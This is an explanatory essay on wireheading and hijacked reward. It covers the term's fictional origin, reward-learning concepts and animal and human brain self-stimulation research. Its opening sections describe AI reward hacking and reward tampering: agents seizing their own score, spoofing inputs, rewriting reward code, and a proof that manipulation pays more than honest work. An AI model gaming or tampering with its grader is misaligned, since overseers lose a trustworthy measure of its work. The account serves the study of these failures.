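# Wireheading, addiction and hijacked reward in animals, people and AI

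## What wireheading means and the terms needed to study it

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward signal directly, without achieving what the signal normally tracks. The best-known case is a rat with an electrode in its brain and a lever that switches on the current. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered at McGill University in 1953 that rats will work for such stimulation, a behaviour researchers now call brain self-stimulation. Later writers have extended "wireheading" to cover drug use, junk food, social media and AI systems that interfere with their own scoring.

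The usual story is that those rats pressed the lever, neglected everything else and starved. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, gives the strong version, in which some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Many readers conclude that anything that learns from reward will give up everything else once it can reach the source of the reward. The premise appears in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, which calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do for an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. People also learn from reward, yet most say no when researchers ask whether they would plug into a machine that supplied whatever pleasant experiences they liked.

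An essay in The Conversation by a computational neuroscientist and a historian reports that no rats died in the original 1950s experiments and that the starvation story began as a rumour. Rats did starve in later experiments, though in one that Shizgal describes in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, they could eat only in the chamber that held the lever. People's refusal is harder to explain. They may differ from rats in some way that matters, or they might not act as they say they would. The premise that learning from reward makes a creature pursue reward may also be wrong.

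### The origin of the word

The wirehead is a character from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in January 1969, and later printings call it "Death by Ecstasy". As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts, a detective in the year 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning, after weeks of starving while a current stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. In AbeBooks' extract from *Death by Ecstasy*, the device on the dead man's head is "a current addict's transformer" with a cord running to the wall socket. The detective does not believe that his friend would have chosen this, and he is right, because the friend was murdered.

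The word itself may not date from 1969. The Conversation says Niven coined it in the novella, but a contributor to the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed the text and found only "current addiction". The contributor located "wirehead" in another Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to credit Niven with the word and leave the year open. The idea is older than both stories and the electrodes. According to The Conversation, Olaf Stapledon was writing in the 1930s about skullcaps that produced ecstasy by stimulating the brain directly.

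AI researchers borrowed the term for machines. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) relays a definition from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which people want an AI to optimise some property of the world, a system measures that property, and the AI takes control of the measuring system instead. The definition doesn't require the machine to feel anything. In both the human and the AI senses of the word, a signal no longer tracks what it was supposed to track, and any argument from one sense to the other has to rest on that shared structure.

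### Reward, reinforcement and goals

A household example can introduce the terms. A father wants his daughter to keep her room tidy. Each evening he looks in from the doorway, and if the floor is clear, he puts a star on a chart.

The star is the *reward signal*, a quantity that a learner receives after acting and that changes how it acts later. The father's rule, a star for a clear floor, is the *reward function*, which turns events into reward signals. If the girl tidies more often once the stars begin, the stars have strengthened the behaviour they followed, which is called *reinforcement*. Her *goal* is whatever she is trying to bring about, and we can't tell what it is from the chart alone. She may want the star, her father's approval, or a floor she can walk across in the dark. In an animal, the reward signal and the reward function are both in the brain and are products of evolution.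 In an AI system, they are usually software, and the process that scores the system's outputs is called the *grader*.

A rule can fail without anyone interfering with it. Suppose the girl piles every toy on the bed. The floor is clear, so she earns the star under the rule, but the room is no tidier. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on a reward measure by means its designers did not intend. The Conversation's illustration of wireheading, a kitchen robot that is rewarded for using cleaning fluid and so pours it down the sink, is also an example of reward hacking. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) reserve "wireheading" for the subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. They make this distinction for the practical reason that a better rule would fix the kitchen robot's behavior, whereas an agent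 that can manipulate the measurement would defeat the better rule just as easily.

### Reinforced, wanted, enjoyed

People who tell the story of the rats often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the reward reinforced the lever-pressing, that the rats wanted the reward, and that they enjoyed it.

If the girl tidies on more evenings than before, that is enough to show reinforcement. To learn whether she wants the stars, her father could announce that she will now earn them for feeding the cat instead of tidying. If she stops tidying and feeds the cat, she was tidying to get stars. If she keeps tidying, she had some other goal or has formed a habit. To learn whether she enjoys getting a star, he would have to watch her face or ask her.

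Self-stimulating rats pass part of the test for wanting. Shizgal notes that a rat whose path to the lever is blocked will look for another path, which a fixed habit would not produce. But repeated pressing need not imply a pleasant state because, on the view he describes, much of the control of action is unconscious. The best-known version of the distinction between wanting and liking comes from the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward or its cues exert on behaviour, and "liking" for the pleasure taken in the reward. Shizgal cites human studies in which the two diverge. In one, partly blocking the body's production of dopamine reduced craving for a drug without consistently reducing the euphoria that participants reported. Roy Wise, another leading researcher, disputes Robinson and Berridge's reading of the animal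 evidence, but long-term drug users often say they still crave a drug that no longer makes them high.

*Substance use disorder* is the clinical term for harmful, poorly controlled drug use. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists eleven criteria for diagnosing it, including craving, failed attempts to cut down, neglect of work or family, withdrawal, and tolerance (a shrinking response to the same dose). Pleasure is not a criterion, so a person can take a drug regularly and enjoy it a great deal without meeting the definition. Meeting two or three criteria within a year counts as mild, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe. "Addiction" usually refers to the severe end.

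For AI systems, the most important distinction is between what training has reinforced and what the system wants. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. A system is *reward-seeking* only if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Some researchers argue that reinforcement need not produce reward-seeking.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the neurons that release it in the midbrain are central to most accounts of brain self-stimulation. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such neurons in monkeys while the animals learned which signals preceded a reward. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski then noticed that the firing resembled a quantity from machine learning, the *reward prediction error*. This is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected,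 and it drives learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the situation the learner was in, and s′ is the situation it is in now. V is the learner's prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose a star is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and s is the moment when the girl, her floor clear, hears footsteps on the stairs. On the first evening she predicts nothing, so V(s) is 0. She gets the star and no further reward is due, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. If she corrects her prediction by half the error, V(s) becomes 0.5. On the second evening δ is only 0.5, and V(s) rises to 0.75. Some weeks later V(s) is close to 1 and δ is close to 0, because she now expects the star. If her father then forgets it, δ = 0 + 0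 − 1 = −1. By this time the footsteps also produce a prediction error. She cannot predict when they will come, so when she hears them δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, before any star has appeared. Dopamine neurons behave in much this way. They fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, or after a cue the animal has learned to associate with the reward, and their firing dips when an expected reward fails to come.

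On this theory, an electrode produces a false error signal. The current sets off a burst of dopamine, the brain responds as if things had gone better than predicted, and the value of the lever goes up although nothing good has happened. Shizgal calls the rat "the victim of a hallucination of value". He also points out that if every pulse adds to the prediction, weak stimulation should eventually drive it to the same ceiling as strong stimulation, yet rats with long experience still prefer the stronger current. To resolve this, he proposes that the current excites the dopamine neurons indirectly, through other cells, which would allow an inhibitory signal carrying the prediction to cancel the burst. Either way, the formula describes reinforcement and has no term for pleasure.

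### Three points of attack

Tampering can occur at three points between an event in the world and a change in behaviour: the inputs to the reward function, the function itself, and the reward signal.

| Point of attack | The star chart | Animals and people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | The girl sticks a star on the chart herself | Electrodes, drugs | A game-playing program exploits a bug to write its own score |
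| The inputs | She unscrews the bulb so that her father cannot see the mess | Oversized dummy eggs, virtual reality | A self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to have arrived |
| The function | She talks her father into giving a star every evening regardless | Perhaps long drug use, where it changes how the brain responds to later rewards | An agent writes its own software update, with reward fixed at the maximum |

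Most of the AI examples, including the hypothetical cases of the car and the software update, come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). *Reward tampering* is the general name for interfering with the process that computes the reward or with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat these as two categories, and put tampering with the reward function's output in the same category as tampering with its code. For animals it helps to separate output from code, because an electrode can deliver a false signal without changing the brain's rules for valuing food and water.

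In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) write ř for the true reward and r for the reward the agent observes, with r = d(ř), where d is any distortion the agent has introduced. For example, a chess judge might issue 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which an unaltered sensor passes on unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor so that d always returns 1, it observes a reward of 1 after every game, including the ones it loses.

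Attacks on the inputs are the least clear-cut category, because whoever is fooled by a stimulus may not have made it. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred a larger, more heavily spotted fake egg to their own. Such a fake is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. The experimenter made the egg, so the bird has not tampered with anything. People often design the stimuli that fool them, and Everitt and colleagues cite virtual reality as a case in which humans deliberately deceive their own reward functions. Much of what is called hijacked reward falls between these two cases, with one party building the stimulus and another responding to it.

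Africa and Ting prove that, under certain assumptions, manipulating the reward yields more than honest work. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, some manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most some amount *m* below 1. Manipulating for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing one step of honest work first, and behaving as well as possible afterwards, is worth at most *m* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − *m*. If the girl's father forgets one star in five, tidying yields 0.8 on average, and sticking on her own star yields 0.2 more. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the trick never runs out and never brings punishment. The conclusion also concerns only the policy that collects the most reward, which a learner may not find. A girl who has never thought of touching the chart will go on tidying, and every star she earns will strengthen that habit.

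### What each kind of study can establish

In an experiment, researchers change one condition and hold the rest steady, so they can tell what caused a difference in behaviour. But the result may not hold in a different setting. A rat alone in a bare box, for example, has little to do besides press a lever, and it may respond to the lever differently in another box.

Case reports can include patients' own descriptions of what they felt, which studies of rats cannot. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes press buttons to stimulate their own brains, and some reported intense pleasure and a compulsion to repeat it. Reports like these show that an effect can occur in people, but not how often, because Heath studied only a few patients, who were ill, and had no comparison group. Later researchers have also disputed whether the patients were describing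 pleasure at all.

The *AIXIjs* demonstration simulates an agent on a grid with one special tile, where it can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. For an agent built to maximise observed reward, nothing else on the grid is worth as much. The programmers supplied both the tile and the maximiser. Much like a proof, the simulation shows what follows from those assumptions, but it leaves open whether any animal or trained network fits them.

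Population surveys include people whom clinics never see, such as those who took a drug for years and then stopped without help, so they are the best source on how common addiction and recovery are. But they rely on people to remember accurately and answer honestly. They also can't easily separate a drug's effects from the circumstances of the people who chose to take it, because nobody assigned the respondents to take drugs.

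Hypothetical choices are the most direct evidence on whether people would refuse a pleasure machine, but respondents give up nothing by turning down an imaginary one. They may also say no because they don't want the surgery or doubt that the machine would work, without objecting to the pleasure itself.

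## Experiments in which animals stimulate their own brains

Olds and Milner discovered brain self-stimulation by accident. Milner and a fellow graduate student, Seth Sharpless, theorised that rewards reinforce behaviour by exciting the reticular formation, a net of cells in the brainstem that helps to control arousal. The theory did badly in tests, because the rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received electrical stimulation. Then, as Shizgal recounts, Olds prepared a rat whose electrode missed the reticular formation and ended up in the basal forebrain. This rat kept returning to where it had received the current, and when the experimenters moved the rewarded spot, the rat searched the new area instead. Olds then taught it to press a lever for the stimulation.

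The paper that followed, Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), was hard to reconcile with the leading theory at the time, which held that a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger. That theory implied that an animal would work to reduce activity in its brain, but this one worked to stimulate it.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal with and without a rewarding current. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate depended on where the tip of the electrode lay. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour with the tip at the front of the forebrain, 400 to 1,100 at the front of the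 hypothalamus, often around 5,000 at the back of it, and as many as 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. In an early attempt to sample sites at random, Olds tried 76 electrodes. Rats worked for the current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11 and did neither at the other 29.

Olds thought a rat in a small box might be pressing the pedal out of compulsion rather than to get the current, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats running for stimulation became as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their first run of each day is the strongest evidence, because they had not yet had any current that might have made them want more. The time for that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. In another apparatus, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach their next three stimulations. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to get the current than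 rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to eat.

### Whether the rats starved

Olds also gave rats constant access to the pedal for a day or two. One, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down much sooner. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but still only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Rats stimulated at some sites were very persistent, but the runs were too short to show whether a rat would keep pressing until it starved.

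The evidence for starvation comes from experiments in which rats had to choose between eating and pressing a lever for current. The starving rats that Shizgal describes, which could eat only in the chamber with the lever, come from Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). A rat that can eat only during a short session misses its meal if it presses throughout, but a rat that always has food in reach can press for an hour and eat afterwards. Short daily feeding times are also dangerous without brain stimulation. Rats that have a running wheel and only a short daily period with food can run, eat less than resting rats and lose weight until they die.

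In the same year, G. Spies gave hungry rats a series of choices between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose the current even after long periods without food, but rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not prefer it. The lateral hypothalamus was then known as the "feeding centre", so Spies suggested that the current imitated the signal of having eaten. If so, the rats passed up food because they no longer felt hungry, not because the current was better than food.

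Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested that explanation with 16 rats. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day and then had 30 minutes in a box with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. The researchers later repeated the procedure with food. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept pressing for both. Rossi and Stutz had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they then played the same pattern of current back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank normally. The current had not removed their hunger or thirst, so the rats that neglected food had apparently preferred the stimulation.

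All eight of those rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle or in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region where its fibres come together. The other eight had no electrodes in the bundle, and they had also pressed less for the current before any food or water was available, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the electrode's site from that of a stronger reward. One half is also not a fair estimate for rats in general, because Rossi and Stutz had already dropped six animals that pressed too little.

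A rat will give up food for brain stimulation if the electrode is in the right place and the rat has to choose between them. But Rossi and Stutz's rats had only half an hour a day to choose, so their behaviour does not show that a rat would starve if it had food in reach all day.

### Why the pressing goes on

A rat that drinks sugar water slows down as its gut fills. Brain stimulation leaves nothing to accumulate in the body, which Shizgal suggests is one reason the appetite for it does not fade. The current also bypasses the tongue and nose, which may be why food in the gut reduces the value of a sugar solution more than that of stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice pressed a lever for food less as they filled up, but their pressing for light that activated dopamine neurons did not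 decline.

The forebrain rats that slowed down are one exception. Olds also found hypothalamic sites where hunger made rats press faster, and Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found sites where feeding monkeys weakened their self-stimulation. At these sites, the current probably excites cells that normally respond to food.

Animals that press insatiably do not necessarily want as much current as possible. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment by Stein and Ray in which rats had two levers. Both delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. The two rats whose records the page shows switched between the levers over four and six hours, keeping the current within a narrow range, although they could have driven it up by staying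 at the first lever. One possible reason is that a stronger current spreads further. Olds found places in the middle of the hypothalamus where raising the current reduced pressing because it had begun to reach cells with a punishing effect.

### What stimulation is worth to a rat

The brain seems to value electrical stimulation on the same scale as natural rewards. Shizgal cites evidence that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle substitutes for food or water about as well as more of the same food or water does. Rats can also compare a burst of current with a taste of sugar, and they value the two together more than either alone. They do not always prefer the current, however. When rats could choose between current and sugar pellets, they preferred the sugar in some cases and showed no preference in others, depending on the pulse frequency and the number of pellets.

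Pressing rates are a poor measure of value, because a rat may press slowly for a reward it values highly if the current makes its muscles twitch. Shizgal's group instead varies two things and records how the rat spends its time. One is the strength of the stimulation, which the researchers set by the number of pulses per second. The other is its price, the total time for which the rat must hold down a lever to earn one burst. While it holds the lever it cannot groom, explore or rest. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, give an equation for the result. If the share of time spent working can range from 0 to 1, it reduces to:

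T = Rᵃ / (Rᵃ + (P/Q)ᵃ), where R = Fᵍ / (Fᵍ + Hᵍ)

T is the share of time the rat spends working for stimulation. R is the intensity of the reward, as a fraction of the maximum. It rises with the pulse frequency F and reaches one half when F equals H. P is the price, and Q is the price at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest reward. The exponents a and g set how sharply the rat responds to changes.

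Suppose Q is 10 seconds and a is 2. If the rat must work 10 seconds for each stimulation, it spends half its time working for the strongest one. If it must work only 5 seconds, the share rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the experimenter keeps the requirement at 10 seconds but halves the intensity, the share falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%. Plotting these shares against intensity and required work time gives a surface shaped like the corner of a plateau, which the group calls the reward mountain. The rat in the famous story is on top of the plateau, where the current is strong and takes only a single press to get. When the current is weaker or takes more work to get, the same rat goes back to grooming and exploring.

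### Pleasure or "wanting"

Olds called the sites "pleasure centers" in the title of a 1956 magazine article. The case against that name began with the finding that current at some of them also makes a well-fed rat eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), by Margules and Olds, reported that every rat that ate in response to the current also stimulated itself at a high rate. The obvious explanation was that the current made food taste better.

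Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human infants, move their mouths and tongues in one way when they taste something sweet and in another when they taste something bitter. If the current made food more enjoyable, it should have increased the rats' responses to sweetness. It made them eat but did not increase those responses, and Shizgal notes that such stimulation may even weaken them. Berridge and Robinson conclude that the current produces "wanting" without "liking".

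Wise contests this reading. His own theory also describes a state that promotes flexible pursuit, which he calls motivational arousal, but he thinks pleasure usually accompanies it. A rat that works hard for the current would then usually be enjoying it. The face test can't rule this out, because it measures whether the current makes *food* more pleasant, and the current might feel good without making food taste better. The test does show that increased pursuit is not, on its own, evidence of increased pleasure.

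Whether an animal pursues brain stimulation can depend on the test. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) used light to excite one of two kinds of cell in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives dopamine. Mice touched a metal spout to turn on the light, and the researchers moved the spout every three days. Mice that could excite the first kind of cell averaged more than 500 touches in half an hour, and they also sought out a corner of a chamber where the light came on. Mice that could excite the second kind touched the spout dozens to hundreds of times but showed no preference for the corner, and a few gradually came to avoid it. The spout test alone would have suggested that both kinds of stimulation were rewarding.

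### Dopamine neurons under light

An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip. Cole and colleagues used optogenetics to target particular cells instead. In this technique, researchers give selected neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then activate them with light from an implanted optical fibre. Rats will work vigorously for light that excites only their midbrain dopamine neurons, so activity in those neurons is sufficient for self-stimulation, though it may not be necessary.

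For nearly forty years, the standard view was that electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle is rewarding because it excites dopamine neurons indirectly. The dopamine fibres there are so thin that the usual currents barely excite them, so researchers supposed that the current excites thicker fibres, which then excite the dopamine neurons. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues tested this explanation in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) by giving rats a drug that makes released dopamine linger. When rats worked for pulses of light that excited their dopamine neurons, the drug reduced the number of pulses needed for a given reward and increased the amount of work the rats would do. In an earlier experiment with electrical stimulation, the same drug had changed only the amount of work.

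The difference matters because reward intensity levels off as the pulses get faster. A drug that reduces the number of pulses needed must act before that levelling off, while one that only makes a rat willing to work more for the stimulation can act after it. If the signal followed a single chain, the dopamine neurons would have to come after the levelling off to explain the electrical result, and before it to explain the result with light. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues therefore propose parallel routes, one of them through dopamine, that join further along. Their argument depends on their model of how reward intensity grows, and they did not observe the other route directly. But Shizgal co-wrote the paper, and the proposal revises his earlier view that the current works through the dopamine neurons. It also makes it harder to explain all self-stimulation as a false reward prediction error.

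In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) asked what a rat expects when it works for a burst of dopamine. When something surprises a rat, its dopamine neurons briefly fire at about 10 to 20 pulses a second, but self-stimulation experiments often use 50 or more. The researchers gave six rats one-second bursts of stimulation at 20 pulses a second and five rats bursts at 50. Each rat learned that one sound came before the stimulation and another before a sugar pellet. It then learned to press one lever for stimulation and another for sugar, and the number of presses required rose from one to an average of ten.

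Both groups kept working steadily for sugar as the number of presses required rose. The 50-pulse rats did the same for stimulation, while the 20-pulse rats pressed for it when one press was enough but largely gave up as more were required. In a final test, the researchers played the sounds while neither lever delivered anything. The sound for stimulation sent the 50-pulse rats to the stimulation lever in particular, as though they expected that specific reward. It had no such effect on the 20-pulse rats.

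Yet the slower bursts did affect learning. In a separate group of nine rats, Millard and colleagues added a new sound to a light that already predicted food. Rats normally learn little about such a sound, because the light already predicts the food. But when a 20-pulse burst came with the food, the rats learned that the sound predicted food too. So a dopamine signal at roughly its natural rate could drive learning about other things without being much of a reward itself. This is direct evidence against the assumption that whatever drives an animal's learning must also be what the animal seeks.

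The groups were small, and the boundary between the two rates is probably not sharp. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, also used 20 pulses a second, but in three-second bursts, and their mice kept working when each burst required three nose pokes. Longer bursts may make up for a lower pulse rate, or mice poking their noses may differ from rats pressing levers.

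### Mice that persist through shocks

Olds had measured how much pain rats would accept for stimulation, but he did not report how much they differed from one another. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva studied such differences. In Pascoli's *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), mice first learned to press a lever that shone light on their dopamine neurons. When they then had to endure electric shocks to keep receiving the light, only a fraction kept pressing.

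Yang and colleagues paired every third burst of light with a half-second foot shock, in one-hour sessions on three consecutive days. They used a clustering program to sort the mice into those that persisted and those that cut back. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, from Lüscher's group, describes a similar schedule of shocks with mice taking cocaine.

| Study | Reward and condition | Mice that persisted |
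|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Light, control group | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| | Light, before silencing the superior colliculus | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| | The same mice, during silencing | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| | Light, before activating the superior colliculus | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| | The same mice, during activation | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* | Cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) |

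At least half of the mice in each of these groups cut back once the reward came with pain, without further intervention. The exact shares deserve less weight, because a program that sorts mice into two clusters will split them even if they differ only by degree.

The mice that persisted had collected more light during training, before there were any shocks. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that poking had already become more of a habit for them. The persistent mice do not seem to have felt less pain than the others, since both groups reacted equally quickly to a hot plate. They also do not seem to have wanted the light more, since both groups gave up at about the same point when Yang and colleagues kept raising the number of pokes needed for each burst.

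Interventions at two places in the brain can change which mice persist. Pascoli and colleagues found that persistent mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to weigh up outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. Strengthening these connections in mice that had stopped made them press compulsively, and weakening them in persistent mice reduced compulsive pressing. Yang and colleagues studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that triggers defensive reactions to threats. It responded less to the shocks in persistent mice, and silencing it made most of the others persist too. The evidence that activating it has the opposite effect is weaker, because the number of persistent mice fell from 12 to 7 in a group of 24, which could easily be chance.

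It is still unclear what kind of failure this persistence is. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher and colleagues write that the light experiments suggest too much influence from the cortex, whereas much of the research on addicted people and animals suggests too little, with habit taking over from deliberate choice. They think part of the conflict may come from treating seeking a drug and taking it as the same behaviour.

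It is also not yet known why one mouse persists and another stops. The Geneva mice were genetically identical and had the same training. In Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), the researchers suggest that each animal's earlier experiences may have changed how its genes work, but they had not yet tested this.

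## Patients whose reward system was stimulated by electrodes or medication

Doctors have also put electrodes into people's brains since the 1950s, at first in psychiatric experiments and later to treat pain, Parkinson's disease, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Far more people have taken medicines that act on dopamine, so researchers can estimate how common compulsive behaviour is among them as well as describe it.

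### Robert Heath's patients

Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of his early electrode patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and some kept their electrodes for years. He was particularly interested in the septal region, which is near where the electrode in Olds's first rat had ended up.

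Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate several places in their own brains. One had narcolepsy, which causes sudden sleep, and for 17 weeks he carried a small stimulator with a counter. He most often pressed the button that stimulated his septal region. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, recounts in *Physical Control of the Mind* that this button made the man feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but that he could never reach it and often became impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it besides pleasure.

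The second patient, who had epilepsy, enjoyed septal stimulation too. But he also kept pressing a button that made him irritable, because the current made him feel he was about to recall a memory and he was trying to bring it into focus. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, which nobody could have learned from the number of presses alone.

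Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. He stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever the staff took the device away. His rate in the three-hour session, 400 presses an hour, was about twice that of Olds's rats with electrodes at the front of the forebrain, but far below the thousands an hour that Olds recorded at the back of the hypothalamus.

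Whether B-19 enjoyed the stimulation is less certain. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) lists pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence among the states he reported, but in the researchers' words. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt good. Kent Berridge, who doubts that most such electrodes caused much pleasure, says in the BBC's *The science of addiction* that it made B-19 "very, very sexually aroused". It made him want sex more, rather than replacing it, and made him want to press the button again. But arousal can be pleasant, and the missing quotation is weak evidence by itself that he felt no pleasure, since Heath may not have written down what he said.

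A more serious problem is that Heath's patients may have been trying to please him. *The man who fried gay people's brains* (Colvile, 2016) reports that Elliot Valenstein heard this from people he spoke to about the experiments. This is hearsay, but something similar had happened before at Tulane. Heath had announced that a substance from the blood of people with schizophrenia produced its symptoms in anyone who received it. A former colleague told Colvile that patients had acted out the symptoms because they realised Heath wanted them to, and that the substance had no effect when other doctors gave it. Valenstein also criticised Heath for working without proper controls. For example, if B-19 had also been given a dummy button and had pressed it far less often, it would have been harder to argue that he was only trying to please Heath.

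In the B-19 experiment, Heath tried to make a gay man heterosexual. He paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 while the researchers stimulated B-19's brain. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, although a colleague of Heath's says B-19 had himself asked for help with his sexuality. Heath declared the treatment a success, but the same colleague remembered B-19 as having little interest in sex of any kind.

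Consent was a problem elsewhere in the programme too. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, describe another Tulane experiment, from 1963, in which researchers connected a lever and a button to "rewarding" and "aversive" electrodes in a 35-year-old man's brain and kept changing what each one did. The researchers called him "clearly nonnormal" and did not record that he had consented or knew what the experiment was for. Baumeister (2000) writes in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that published accounts of Heath's work were almost all admiring for nearly twenty years. He told Colvile that the experiments were "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time. The abuses also make the results less reliable, because patients who depend on a doctor for treatment or their freedom have good reason to tell him what he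 hopes to hear.

### Compulsive use of a pain implant

The human case most like the popular story of the rat began as a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station for sensation. She could turn on the current herself and adjust its strength with a dial. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she left it on at 75% of maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the bursts did not bring her to orgasm.

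Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes doctors' account of a woman who used a dial to control her brain implant. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, her compulsive use became associated with anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, periods of drinking too much fluid, and almost complete inactivity.

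The patient was clearly driven to use the device, but her descriptions don't suggest pure pleasure. She described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, and she was extremely thirsty. Relief from pain may have been another reason she kept the current on. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, her verbal abilities worsened, and her stress hormone levels rose.

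This woman tried to push the current past the device's limit, unlike the rats in Stein and Ray's experiment, which kept it within a narrow range. She also asked for help in stopping, so stimulation had not replaced all her other goals. Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case cannot show how common this is, especially since doctors have little reason to write up a patient who uses such an implant without trouble. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to follow everyone who received such a device and could control the current.

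### Deep brain stimulation as a treatment

In most modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device under the skin sends pulses continuously, and a clinician sets the voltage. The patient doesn't have to do anything to receive each pulse, so there is no action, such as pressing a lever, for the stimulation to reinforce.

Patients often feel little when their reward system is stimulated. When Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression, the patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one man noticed no change but said that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. A woman said during stimulation that she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years earlier. The researchers reported no "liking" effects in these patients.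 The current seems to have prompted an interest in doing things, although the two remarks could be a coincidence.

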